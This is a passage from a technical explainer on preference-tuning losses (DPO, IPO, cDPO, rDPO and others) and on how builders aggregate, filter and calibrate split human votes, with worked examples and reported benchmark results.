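One remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), keeps DPO but replaces the certainty of a hard label with a probability such as 0.9. If the builder has a soft label for each pair, cDPO uses it as p, and the best margin is the one in the DPO column of the first table. If the builder has only single votes, cDPO smooths them all by the same amount, ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the best margin is finite, but it is 21.97 for both clear-cut and contested pairs.

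Uniform smoothing is also an odd response to label noise. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes the usual noise model, in which each true preference has a small probability ε of being flipped when it is recorded. Suppose everyone prefers A but a tenth of the labels are flipped, so 90 percent of them favor A. Smoothing by another tenth lowers this to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, which is further from the true 100 percent.

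*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects in the other direction, with a loss called rDPO. Write L(A) for the DPO loss when the label says that A won, and L(B) for the loss when it says that B won. For a recorded win by A, rDPO uses

[(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the example, nine labels in ten give 0.9 L(A) − 0.1 L(B), and one in ten gives 0.9 L(B) − 0.1 L(A). The L(B) terms cancel in the average, which leaves 0.8 L(A). Dividing by 0.8 gives L(A), so on average the corrected loss equals the loss from clean labels.

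In this example, however, clean labels are unanimous, and unanimous labels make DPO's best margin infinite. The problem is worse under rDPO when all the recorded labels on a pair agree, as they always do with one vote. As the margin h grows, L(A) approaches zero while L(B) grows roughly as βh. Since rDPO subtracts a multiple of L(B), its loss falls without limit. With ε = 0.1, the loss is about −1.25 at βh = 10 and −12.5 at βh = 100, whereas the ordinary DPO loss never drops below zero. The gradient that increases the margin doesn't fade to zero either, but levels off in size at βε / (1 − 2ε), or β/8 when ε = 0.1. rDPO has a finite best margin only if the recorded share for A lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε.

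*Provably Robust DPO* proves a bound on how much worse the trained model can be than the best one. The bound is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. It assumes a simple log-linear model and gives little assurance when there are far more parameters than pairs. In tests on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, rDPO performed better with noisy labels than DPO and the practical alternatives did. The noise model allows for contested pairs, because the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and only the additional flips count as noise. If 60 percent of clean labels favour A and noise flips a tenth of all labels, 58 percent of the recorded labels favour A, and rDPO restores the margin that is best for 60 percent. This works only with a good estimate of the flip rate and enough votes, on that pair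 or similar ones, to reveal the split.

### Shrinking the update instead

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* takes another approach for datasets with soft labels. It replaces the probability of each response in the DPO formula with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, using the soft label as the weight. After simplification, the only change is that 2p − 1 multiplies the margin inside the loss:

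−log σ(β(2p − 1)h)

A pair with p = 0.5 has no effect on training. At the start of training, a pair with p = 0.6 has a fifth of the effect of a pair with p = 1, and a pair with p = 0.95 has nine-tenths of it.

This loss still falls forever as h grows, for any p above 0.5. Geometric averaging slows training on contested pairs without giving them a finite target. With long training, the weighting can even reverse. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 46, the push on a unanimous pair has faded to 0.01, but the push on a 60/40 pair at the same margin is 0.2 × 0.285, or about 0.06. The squared loss has a similar variant. It reduces the weight of contested pairs but leaves their target unchanged, whereas averaging IPO over the votes (cIPO) lowers the target itself. The best margins at β = 0.1 are:

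| Loss | Soft label 0.6 | Soft label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 4.05 | Infinite |
| Geometric DPO | Infinite | Infinite |
| cIPO | 1 | 5 |
| Geometric IPO | 5 | 5 |

### Soft labels in tests

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* compares these losses on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The soft labels are the probabilities that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, gave to "(1)" and "(2)" when choosing the better response, averaged over both orders of the pair. Because the standard datasets contained mostly confident labels, the researchers generated new, closer pairs for them. They also built Plasma Plan, a set of plans for everyday activities such as going to see a film, and a version of it with no labels of 0.8 or higher. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answer to PaLM 2-L's own.

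| Method | TL;DR (summaries) | Helpful | Harmless | Plasma Plan | Plasma Plan, labels below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO, hard labels | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| cDPO | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| IPO, hard labels | 20.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 |
| cIPO | 19.7 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
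| Geometric IPO | 21.9 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58.7 | 54.1 |

Geometric averaging improved both losses on every dataset. Surprisingly, cDPO did worse than hard labels on four of the five datasets, even though it fits p most closely. Its disadvantage was largest where the judge was least certain about the labels.

One reason may be that a modest margin often fails to change what the model writes. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Suppose the reference model writes B 20 times as often as A, and 60 percent of judges prefer A. At β = 0.3, cDPO's best margin is 1.35, which multiplies A's odds by about 3.9. B is still about 5 times as likely as A, so greedy decoding will probably still produce B. DPO with a hard label keeps raising A's odds until A is more likely than B. The researchers call this a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text,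 and their other results support this description. When they used the trained models to predict which of two plans the AI rater would prefer, cDPO was the most accurate on average. DPO was right on 94.0 percent of pairs like its training data, but on only 61.6 percent of pairs with plans from GPT-4 and 66.3 percent of pairs with plans from GPT-3.5.

These tests have two limits as evidence about contested human preferences. The soft labels reflect one AI rater's confidence, not the split among people. The same rater then judged the results by picking winners, and the resulting win rate does not reward preserving a minority's preferred answer, so it favours losses that exaggerate small preferences.

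Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, tested hard and soft labels in 12 scenarios with different kinds or degrees of noise, using small networks on artificial problems. The score is the probability that a trained network gives to the best of four candidates, so guessing scores 0.25. Wang writes that hard labels have the advantage in 7 of the 12 scenarios, but in the paper's results table, hard labels scored higher in 10 scenarios with the method Wang calls standard DPO, and soft labels scored higher in 9 with the "anchored" version.

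The names are misleading. This "standard DPO" leaves out the reference model, while the anchored pairwise loss is essentially DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it, with the option of soft labels. The experiment therefore slightly favours soft labels for ordinary DPO, by 0.015 on average. Including the reference model made a much larger difference. Under the heaviest random noise, scores were 0.375 and 0.418 without it and 0.725 and 0.675 with it. However, Wang had trained the reference model on clean data, so it supplied information that the noisy labels lacked.

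### Copying the margins of a reward model

Fisch and colleagues add back the reward model that DPO leaves out, but still avoid reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model on the pairs, then train the language model with a squared loss that is lowest when βh equals the difference between the two rewards. If the reward model scores the long necklace answer 0.4 above the short one, the target margin is 0.4/β, or 4 at β = 0.1. The targets are always finite because the rewards are finite. The second step needs no preference labels, so it can use any number of extra response pairs.

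Fisch and colleagues tested this *reward distillation* on a possible shortcut, summary length. They had a reward model relabel a set of summary comparisons, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 percent of the time. The same reward model scored the results, so its preferences served as the truth. They report that all the versions with distillation beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less. The best version in that range used five reward models with different length biases and, for each batch, trained the language model to match the one closest to its current margins.

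Without an artificial bias, the benefit was small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8 percent of the time, against 64.2 percent for DPO. A reward model trained on single votes can also assign a large reward gap to a contested pair, and distillation will then train the language model to reproduce that gap.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

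The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the margin, which can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the model initially gives each response a probability of 0.10. If the chosen response falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001, the margin rises from 0 to 3.9 and the loss improves, even though the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the DPO loss allows an extreme version of this. If no response appears in more than one pair, and the model can set each response's probability separately, the loss is as low as possible whenever every rejected response has probability zero and every chosen one has a probability above zero, however small. A model can therefore have the lowest possible loss and almost never write any of the chosen responses.

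DPO is especially prone to lowering the probability of the chosen response when the two responses are nearly identical. In the cyclist example, the chosen solution contains "15" and the rejected one "18". A toy model can illustrate the effect with two ten-word responses that differ only in that word. The model ignores word order, and each of the 11 words in its vocabulary starts with a probability of 1/11, or 9.1 percent, at every position. The nine shared words cancel in the margin, so DPO changes only the scores of "15" and "18". If it raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2, the margin reaches 4 and the probability of "15" rises to 45 percent, which makes "15" repeated ten times the most likely ten-word output. Because probabilities must add up to 1, each shared word falls to 6.1 percent. As a result, the chosen response drops to about 13 percent of its original probability, and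 the rejected response drops to 0.2 percent of its own.

Fisch and colleagues show that in this kind of model, the chosen response loses probability faster the more the two responses have in common. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, because near-identical pairs may start to do damage before the model has learned from more distinct ones. The effect should be weaker in a real language model, which can raise the probability of "15" selectively, where the calculation calls for it. Still, Houliston and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues showing that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they differ by only a few edits. Pal and colleagues also propose DPO-Positive, which adds a term to stop the chosen response from losing probability.

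This is a problem for anyone building clear-cut pairs, because the advice for avoiding shortcuts is to make the two responses alike. It may also explain why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' lightly revised answers helped far more under APO-zero, which pushes the chosen response's probability up, than under DPO. IPO's finite target limits how far the two responses' probabilities can separate, but it doesn't stop both from falling.

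A fall in the probability of both training responses isn't always harmful. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* argues that in open-ended writing the model may need to move away from both responses to find better ones, but that losing a correct answer matters more in maths and programming. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, both responses also lost probability on the two datasets that made a model worse, which fits the view that the fall is harmful.

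### Whether IPO does better on language models

Recent experiments don't show a consistent advantage for IPO. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had an AI judge compare the summaries in pairs, counting a win only if the judge picked the same summary in both presentation orders. Rho's method, MADPO, beat IPO by 65 to 68 percentage points (wins minus losses) and DPO by 31 to 35. The paper doesn't compare IPO with DPO directly, but these figures suggest that IPO was weaker. Rho tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method, which gives IPO target margins of 50, 10 and 5, so a target that was too small probably doesn't explain IPO's poor results.

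MADPO treats close and obvious pairs differently. It estimates each pair's reward gap with a reward model, then reweights the pair so that the best margin corresponds to a larger gap for close pairs and a smaller one for obvious pairs. Raising the margin for close pairs produced most of the improvement. With that change alone, the model beat the untrained one by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. Only lowering it for obvious pairs gave 48 to 52.

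This result need not contradict the case for caution on contested pairs, because it is weak evidence about whether the model represents the disagreement properly. A multiplier of 4, the maximum in one of Rho's experiments, turns the necklace pair's reward gap of 0.4 into 1.6, the gap that Bradley–Terry assigns to an 83/17 split. Exaggerating a small majority in this way should raise a win rate if the judge shares the majority's taste.

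Fisch and colleagues tuned IPO and DPO over wide, separate ranges, and distillation still did better than both on the biased summary data. They also identified a flaw in IPO's uniform target. Suppose the data contain a preference for y3 over y2 and another for y2 over y1. With a target of 5 for each pair, y3 ends up 10 above y1. If the data also contain a preference for y3 over y1, that pair has a target of 5 too, and the best compromise puts y3 only 6.7 above y1. More evidence that y3 is better thus reduces its lead. This matters for datasets that rank several responses to a prompt and then compare every pair.

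IPO's limit applies to each round of training separately. If developers use the trained model as the new reference and train again, the margin can grow by up to another 5 units in each round. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that such loops can oscillate or concentrate on very few responses, depending on the settings, and find similar behaviour for DPO. They also identify settings that guarantee stability.

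Chen and colleagues also show that IPO can fail to favour a response that would win every head-to-head vote. Suppose response A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 95 to 5. If all three appear equally often in comparisons, A's average chance of winning is 0.53 and B's is 0.63, counting each response's comparison with itself as one half. With a uniform reference policy, IPO makes B the most likely response because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

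In the older results from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, with hard labels, IPO beat DPO by 3.5 to 5 points on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, but lost by 27 points on Plasma Plan. On the version of Plasma Plan with only uncertain labels, it did no better than the starting model. This looks more like a failure to learn than a cautious response to disagreement, because hard labels don't show which pairs are uncertain. A finite target also doesn't protect against unwanted traits in the data, since the loss that Blank and colleagues call IPO still passed on sycophancy.

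None of these experiments trains models with both losses on several human votes per pair and then checks whether the models' margins follow the votes, although the formulas predict the clearest difference there. On single votes, IPO mainly limits how far training widens the margin between the two responses, and a developer can also limit this in DPO by stopping earlier or smoothing the labels. To compare the losses fairly, a developer would need to tune β separately for each and report the margins the models actually reach, since two runs with the same β may have had very different target margins.

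## Deciding what to do with split votes

Once disagreement is removed from a dataset, the loss can't account for it, so the builder must decide before training what to do with a pair that has three votes for A and two for B. The main options are to keep every vote, record only the majority's choice, average the votes into a soft label, label the pair a tie, drop it, or use it in a different kind of training.

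### Five pairs, seven datasets

Suppose five people judge each of these pairs:

- **Minutes:** the question about three hours. All five pick A.
- **Cyclist:** A is the correct solution and B contains the wrong speed. Four pick A, and one misreads B and picks it.
- **Necklace:** three pick the long answer (A) and two the short one (B).
- **Video game:** A helps to design a game about overthrowing the US government, and B refuses. Two pick A and three pick B.
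- **Notes:** two thank-you notes that differ by a few words. One person picks A, one picks B and three call it a tie.

| Rule | Minutes | Cyclist | Necklace | Video game | Notes | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | 5 A | 4 A, 1 B | 3 A, 2 B | 2 A, 3 B | 1 A, 1 B | 22 |
| Majority | A | A | A | B | None | 4 |
| Average (soft label for A) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Tie unless four agree | A | A | Tie | Tie | Tie | 5 |
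| Drop unless four agree | A | A | None | None | None | 2 |
| Unanimous pairs only | A | None | None | None | None | 1 |
| Imitate the majority's choice unless four agree | A | A | Imitate A | Imitate B | None | 4 |

Under DPO, keeping every vote and averaging the votes give each pair the same optimal margin. The two methods differ only in the weight they give each pair, because an ordinary preference record cannot represent the three tie votes on the notes. The unanimity rule discards the cyclist pair because of one mistaken vote.

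A builder who can check the answer, as with the cyclist pair, should correct mistaken votes before applying any of these rules.

Under the majority rule, collecting more votes leaves less of the minority's opinion in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has many pairs like the necklace one, each with a p of 0.6. With one vote per pair, 40 percent of the records favour the short answer. If the builder takes the majority of five votes, that share falls to 32 percent, and with 25 votes it falls to 15 percent.

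*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a trial with simulated judges, both the voting rule and the make-up of the panel could change the outcome substantially, particularly when the judges' preferences differed.

### An experiment with five rules

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these rules on real ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety training wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

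The study covered 1,761 responses, with an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, averaged over the five qualities. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 39 percent of diverging pairs in MultiPref, because raters in this study scored single responses on a five-point scale. Any difference counted as disagreement, even "agree" against "strongly agree".

The researchers then turned the toxicity ratings into preference pairs in five ways and used DPO to train seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the models' scores before DPO.

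| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

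Unequal amounts of data could explain part of this. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the five training sets, but they must have differed. Keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings supplies about three times as many labels as keeping one per response. If raters disagreed about toxicity as often as about the other qualities, the unanimous set covered only about 260 responses, and it may have done poorly only because it was too small.

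Dataset size is a less likely explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both give one label per response. The five-point scale probably matters more. If three raters answer 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, so majority voting picks one of their ratings at random, while averaging gives 2.67, which rounds to 3. When there are only two raters and they disagree, the pick is always random. This would explain why majority voting did only slightly better than taking the first rater's answer.

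Averaging also hides disagreement. A final rating of 3 could come from three people who all said 3 or from people who said 1, 3 and 5. Since averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, much of the benefit probably came from using everyone's ratings rather than preserving their disagreement. The outcome measure was toxicity, and a lower score doesn't show whether a model reflects minority views. A fairer comparison would be to train models on the same number of pairs from each version and check their answers against each group's ratings.

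The same study found some benefit from finer scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings and by 0.198 when the researchers reduced them to two categories. The two-category version dropped every neutral rating, so it too had less data.

### Ties as a third label

In the example, the notes pair disappears under the majority rule because a preference record has only two possible outcomes. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model adds a third. With d for the difference between the two rewards and α for a setting that controls how common ties are,

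P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting α to 0.53 makes 26 percent of judgments ties when the rewards are equal, which matches the share of ties in MultiPref. At a reward difference of 3, A wins 92 percent of the time, B wins 3 percent, and 5 percent are ties.

To use this in DPO, the developer replaces d with βh. A tie is most probable when the margin is zero, so training on a tie label moves the margin back toward zero whenever training on other pairs has shifted it. Dropping the pair would not correct that shift.

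Because the margin is relative to the reference model, a tie label trains a model that starts out writing B 20 times as often as A to keep that ratio. This is harmless for the thank-you notes, but for the video game pair it preserves whatever tendency the starting model had to help or refuse. Tie labels therefore suit pairs on which people are indifferent better than pairs on which they hold firm and opposing views.

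### Leaving out the hard pairs

The strongest evidence for dropping pairs comes from research on difficulty, which differs from disagreement. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the half it hadn't seen. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results. A pair counts as difficult if its average loss is high, meaning that models trained on other pairs don't favour its chosen response, or even favour the rejected one.

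They then trained only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table compares this with ordinary DPO and with two methods for handling wrong labels. One uses a reward model to find and flip suspicious labels, and the other smooths every label, treating it as 60 percent likely to be right. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates, and Arena-Hard is a set of demanding chat prompts.

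| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Flip suspicious labels | 15.4 | 19.1 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Smooth all labels | 15.2 | 17.7 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Easiest half only | 27.1 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 24.1 |

Leaving out difficult pairs helped much more than trying to repair the labels. Training order mattered little, since shuffled easy pairs worked about as well as those sorted by difficulty.

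On a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs exceed what smaller models can learn.

Training Mistral 7B on only the easiest half of the pairs lowered its score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, to 14.5, compared with 30.4 after ordinary DPO. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of maths examples, which tend to be difficult, and to correct answers given in the wrong format. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the score to 28.6.

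### Imitating the chosen response instead

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that hard pairs are still useful if the model learns from them differently. Their method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the scores an AI judge gave the two responses. It applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen response, whereas DPO can lower it when the two responses are very similar.

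Pang and colleagues also tested the easiest-half method from Gao and colleagues:

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, easiest half | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, easiest half | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
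| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. It was also sensitive to the cut-off between easy and hard pairs. Raising the cut-off from a gap of 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's length-corrected win rate from 14.4 to 6.5, below plain DPO. At 1.5 it was 3.8, about the same as before preference training.

The easiest-half method did much worse here than in its original paper. It raised Llama's raw win rate but not the length-corrected one, which is consistent with what Gao and colleagues admit, that their method favours longer responses. The two teams used different AI judges, so the absolute scores aren't comparable, but the large length-corrected gain from dropping half the data didn't reappear.

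Imitation may have an advantage for contested pairs, though these experiments don't test it. Suppose the builder keeps every vote on the necklace pair and trains the model to imitate the answer chosen in each vote. If those are the only two possible answers, the imitation loss is lowest when the model writes the long answer 60 percent of the time and the short one 40 percent. DPO at β = 0.1 would turn the same votes into odds of 58 to 1 in favor of the long answer. MixDPO doesn't preserve the split, because it imitates only the higher-scoring response.

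### Whether "difficult" means contested

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats differing preferences, pairs that are hard to tell apart, and noisy labels as separate problems. The two measures of difficulty above can mix all three together, and neither uses human votes.

In the easiest pairs shown by Gao and colleagues, the chosen response is clear and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. Around the point where adding more pairs starts to do harm, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding, such as adding two very long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Many of the hardest pairs look mislabelled. One prompt asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The chosen response does so and then describes the coastline at length, while the rejected one gives only the punctuated phrase. Most readers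 would call that label wrong, though someone who likes detail might not.

Gao and colleagues tested for wrong labels by flipping those on the hardest 40 percent of pairs, which didn't help. This doesn't rule out a minority of wrong labels, because flipping helps only if most of the labels are wrong. If 30 percent were wrong, flipping all of them would make 70 percent wrong. The result doesn't rule out evenly split pairs either, since flipping their labels changes nothing on average. The results for larger models are better evidence that some pairs were too hard, since a contested pair doesn't become less contested when a larger model trains on it.

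When each pair has a single vote, filtering by loss can selectively remove the minority's votes. For example, 100 pairs like the necklace one might have 60 votes for long answers and 40 for short ones. A model that has learned this pattern gives p = 0.6 to the long answer in every pair. Its loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, on the pairs where the long answer won and −log 0.4, or 0.92, on the others. Dropping the 40 pairs with the highest loss removes every vote for a short answer. The remaining 60 pairs look unanimous, although people's opinions are still split.

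Score gaps have the opposite weakness, because an AI judge may confidently prefer the long necklace answer, and MixDPO would then treat the pair as easy. Gao and colleagues also found that gaps in GPT-4's ratings hardly differed between their easy and difficult pairs, so the two methods set aside different data. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a third measure, the gap between a reward model's scores, and finds small gaps in almost half of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, so filtering by that measure would discard many pairs. Reward gaps are also a poor sign of disagreement.

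Researchers disagree about whether hard pairs should count for less. *DA-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, weights each pair by its difficulty to reduce overfitting on the easy ones. A builder who wants to remove contested pairs needs several human votes on each pair in at least a sample of the data, to check whether a difficulty filter finds the contested ones.

### Balancing groups of judges

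If the builder knows which group each judge belongs to, they can account for the split in the training goal. Liu and colleagues describe several methods for this, including MinMax-DPO, which minimizes the largest *regret* of any group. A group's regret is how far it falls short of its own best outcome.

The necklace example shows the effect in simplified form. The long answer is preferred by 80 percent of gift shoppers and 30 percent of phone readers. A model that always writes the long answer gives 80 percent of shoppers what they prefer but only 30 percent of phone readers, compared with the 70 percent it would satisfy with the short answer. The phone readers' regret is 40 points and the shoppers' is zero. If the model writes the long answer 60 percent of the time, both groups have a regret of 24 points.

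The balanced model pleases fewer people overall. When shoppers make up 60 percent of users, it pleases 52 percent of people, while always writing the long answer pleases 60 percent. The result also depends on how the builder defines the groups, which is a judgment about whose disadvantage matters. Liu and colleagues describe another method, EM-DPO, that learns the types of preference from the data instead.

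### Why random label flips are a poor substitute

Collecting several votes per pair is expensive, so researchers often simulate imperfect labels by flipping a random share of them. If fewer than half are flipped, most labels on similar pairs still favor the original winner, and more data can make up for the errors. *Provably Robust DPO* gives a bound under which training with 20 percent of labels flipped requires about 2.8 times as many pairs as training with clean labels for the same guarantee.

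Real disagreement doesn't spread evenly over a dataset. Suppose half the pairs are maths problems with unanimous votes and half resemble the necklace pair, with votes split 60/40. Overall, 20 percent of the votes go against the majority, just as if someone had flipped a fifth of the labels at random. A developer who mistakes the disagreement for random noise might use rDPO, the noise-correcting loss from the same paper, with ε = 0.2. That loss treats a recorded share q as if the true share were

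(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the 60/40 pairs, this gives 0.67. At β = 0.1, the best margin rises from 4.05 to 6.93, and the odds of writing the long answer rise from 58:1 to 1,024:1. The unanimous maths pairs contain no noise, yet rDPO raises their margins without limit.

Raters can also disagree along demographic lines. Ali and colleagues found that men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and that Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. These differences carried over into training. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings. A group's votes can shift the labels in the same direction on every pair of a certain kind, so they may not cancel out as random flips tend to.

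Group membership explains only part of the disagreement, though. Within each group that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The level of agreement was about the same among women as among men.

Flipping labels more often on close pairs would make the simulation more realistic, but it would still assume that each pair has one correct winner. Researchers can get closer to real disagreement by flipping only the labels on one topic or from one group of judges. They can then compare the results with those from random flips at the same overall rate. Real votes are better than simulated ones, and *PluriHarms*, a benchmark of human judgments about harm, has about 100 ratings for each of its 150 prompts. It was deliberately built to include many cases on which people disagree.

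## Checking for overconfidence on contested questions

However a developer treats split votes in training, the trained model may not reflect them, so the developer has to test it. "Overconfidence" can mean any of three faults, and a model can have one without the others. A reward model is overconfident about preferences if it gives an answer a 95 percent chance of winning when 60 percent of people prefer it. A language model is overconfident about facts if only 70 percent of the answers it gives with 95 percent confidence are right. A language model is one-sided if it nearly always argues for the same answer to a moral or political question on which informed people split.

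### What to measure

The usual measure for preferences and facts is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester groups cases by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and observed frequency in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. For facts, the observed frequency is the share of correct answers. For preferences, suppose a reward model scores 200 pairs of responses. In 100 pairs, it gives the higher-scoring response a 70 percent chance of being chosen, and people choose it 68 percent of the time. In the other 100, it gives that response a 95 percent chance, and people choose it 75 percent of the time. The differences are 0.02 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.11.

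A reward model can have a low ECE and still be overconfident on contested pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are unanimous and half split 60/40. A model that always assigns the more popular response an 80 percent probability of being preferred has an ECE of zero, because people prefer that response 80 percent of the time on average. But the model is underconfident on the unanimous pairs and overconfident on the contested ones.

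A second measure, *AUROC*, shows whether the model can distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn contested pair gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn agreed one. Random guessing gives 0.5, as does the model that always outputs 80 percent. For factual questions, AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

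A tester can check a model for one-sidedness by asking it the same contested question many times and counting how many answers argue for each side, present both or decline. If 98 answers in 100 argue for the side that 60 percent of people take, the model is one-sided. A single answer isn't enough to show this, because a model that argues for one side 55 percent of the time may give the same answer as one that does so 98 percent of the time.

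### Reward models on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref they also tested two larger published models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion). The table shows the average probability that each reward model gave the response it preferred. This probability can't be below 0.5. On "agreed" pairs no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and on "tied" pairs most annotators called a tie.

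| Reward model | Test pairs | Agreed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

In pairs that most annotators had called a tie, Skywork gave one response a 76 percent chance of winning, on average. Nemotron distinguished ties better, with an average reward gap of 7.33 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 3.48 on tied ones.

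A regression model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 0.86 on tied pairs and 1.22 on diverging pairs. On the pairs where each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, the gap was 1.34. The gap was therefore smaller on diverging pairs than on agreed ones, but it was wider where raters disagreed more strongly, and a developer would want it to be narrower there.

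The Bradley–Terry models were no better at recognizing strong disagreement. Zhang and colleagues treated a small reward gap as a sign of a contested pair and got AUROCs from 0.438 to 0.489, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence on agreed and tied pairs alike, but it did not teach them which pairs divide people. AUROC fell from 0.458 to 0.438 on MultiPref and rose only from 0.482 to 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

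A DPO model can have the same problem, since its margins also imply preference probabilities. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, once with hard labels and once with soft labels. They computed each soft label from the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two responses, so a wide gap gave a target near 1 and a narrow gap gave a target nearer 0.5. On pairs from older preference datasets, ECE was 0.198 with hard labels and 0.097 with soft ones.

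Part of that improvement probably came from better predictions, because accuracy on the same collection rose from 58.3 to 67.7 percent. Soft labels also reduced overfitting. In the third pass through the data, the hard-label model's reward gaps on validation pairs rose sharply while its chat score fell, but the soft-label model's gaps stayed moderate. A developer can track these gaps during training without collecting new votes.

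### Giving each response a spread

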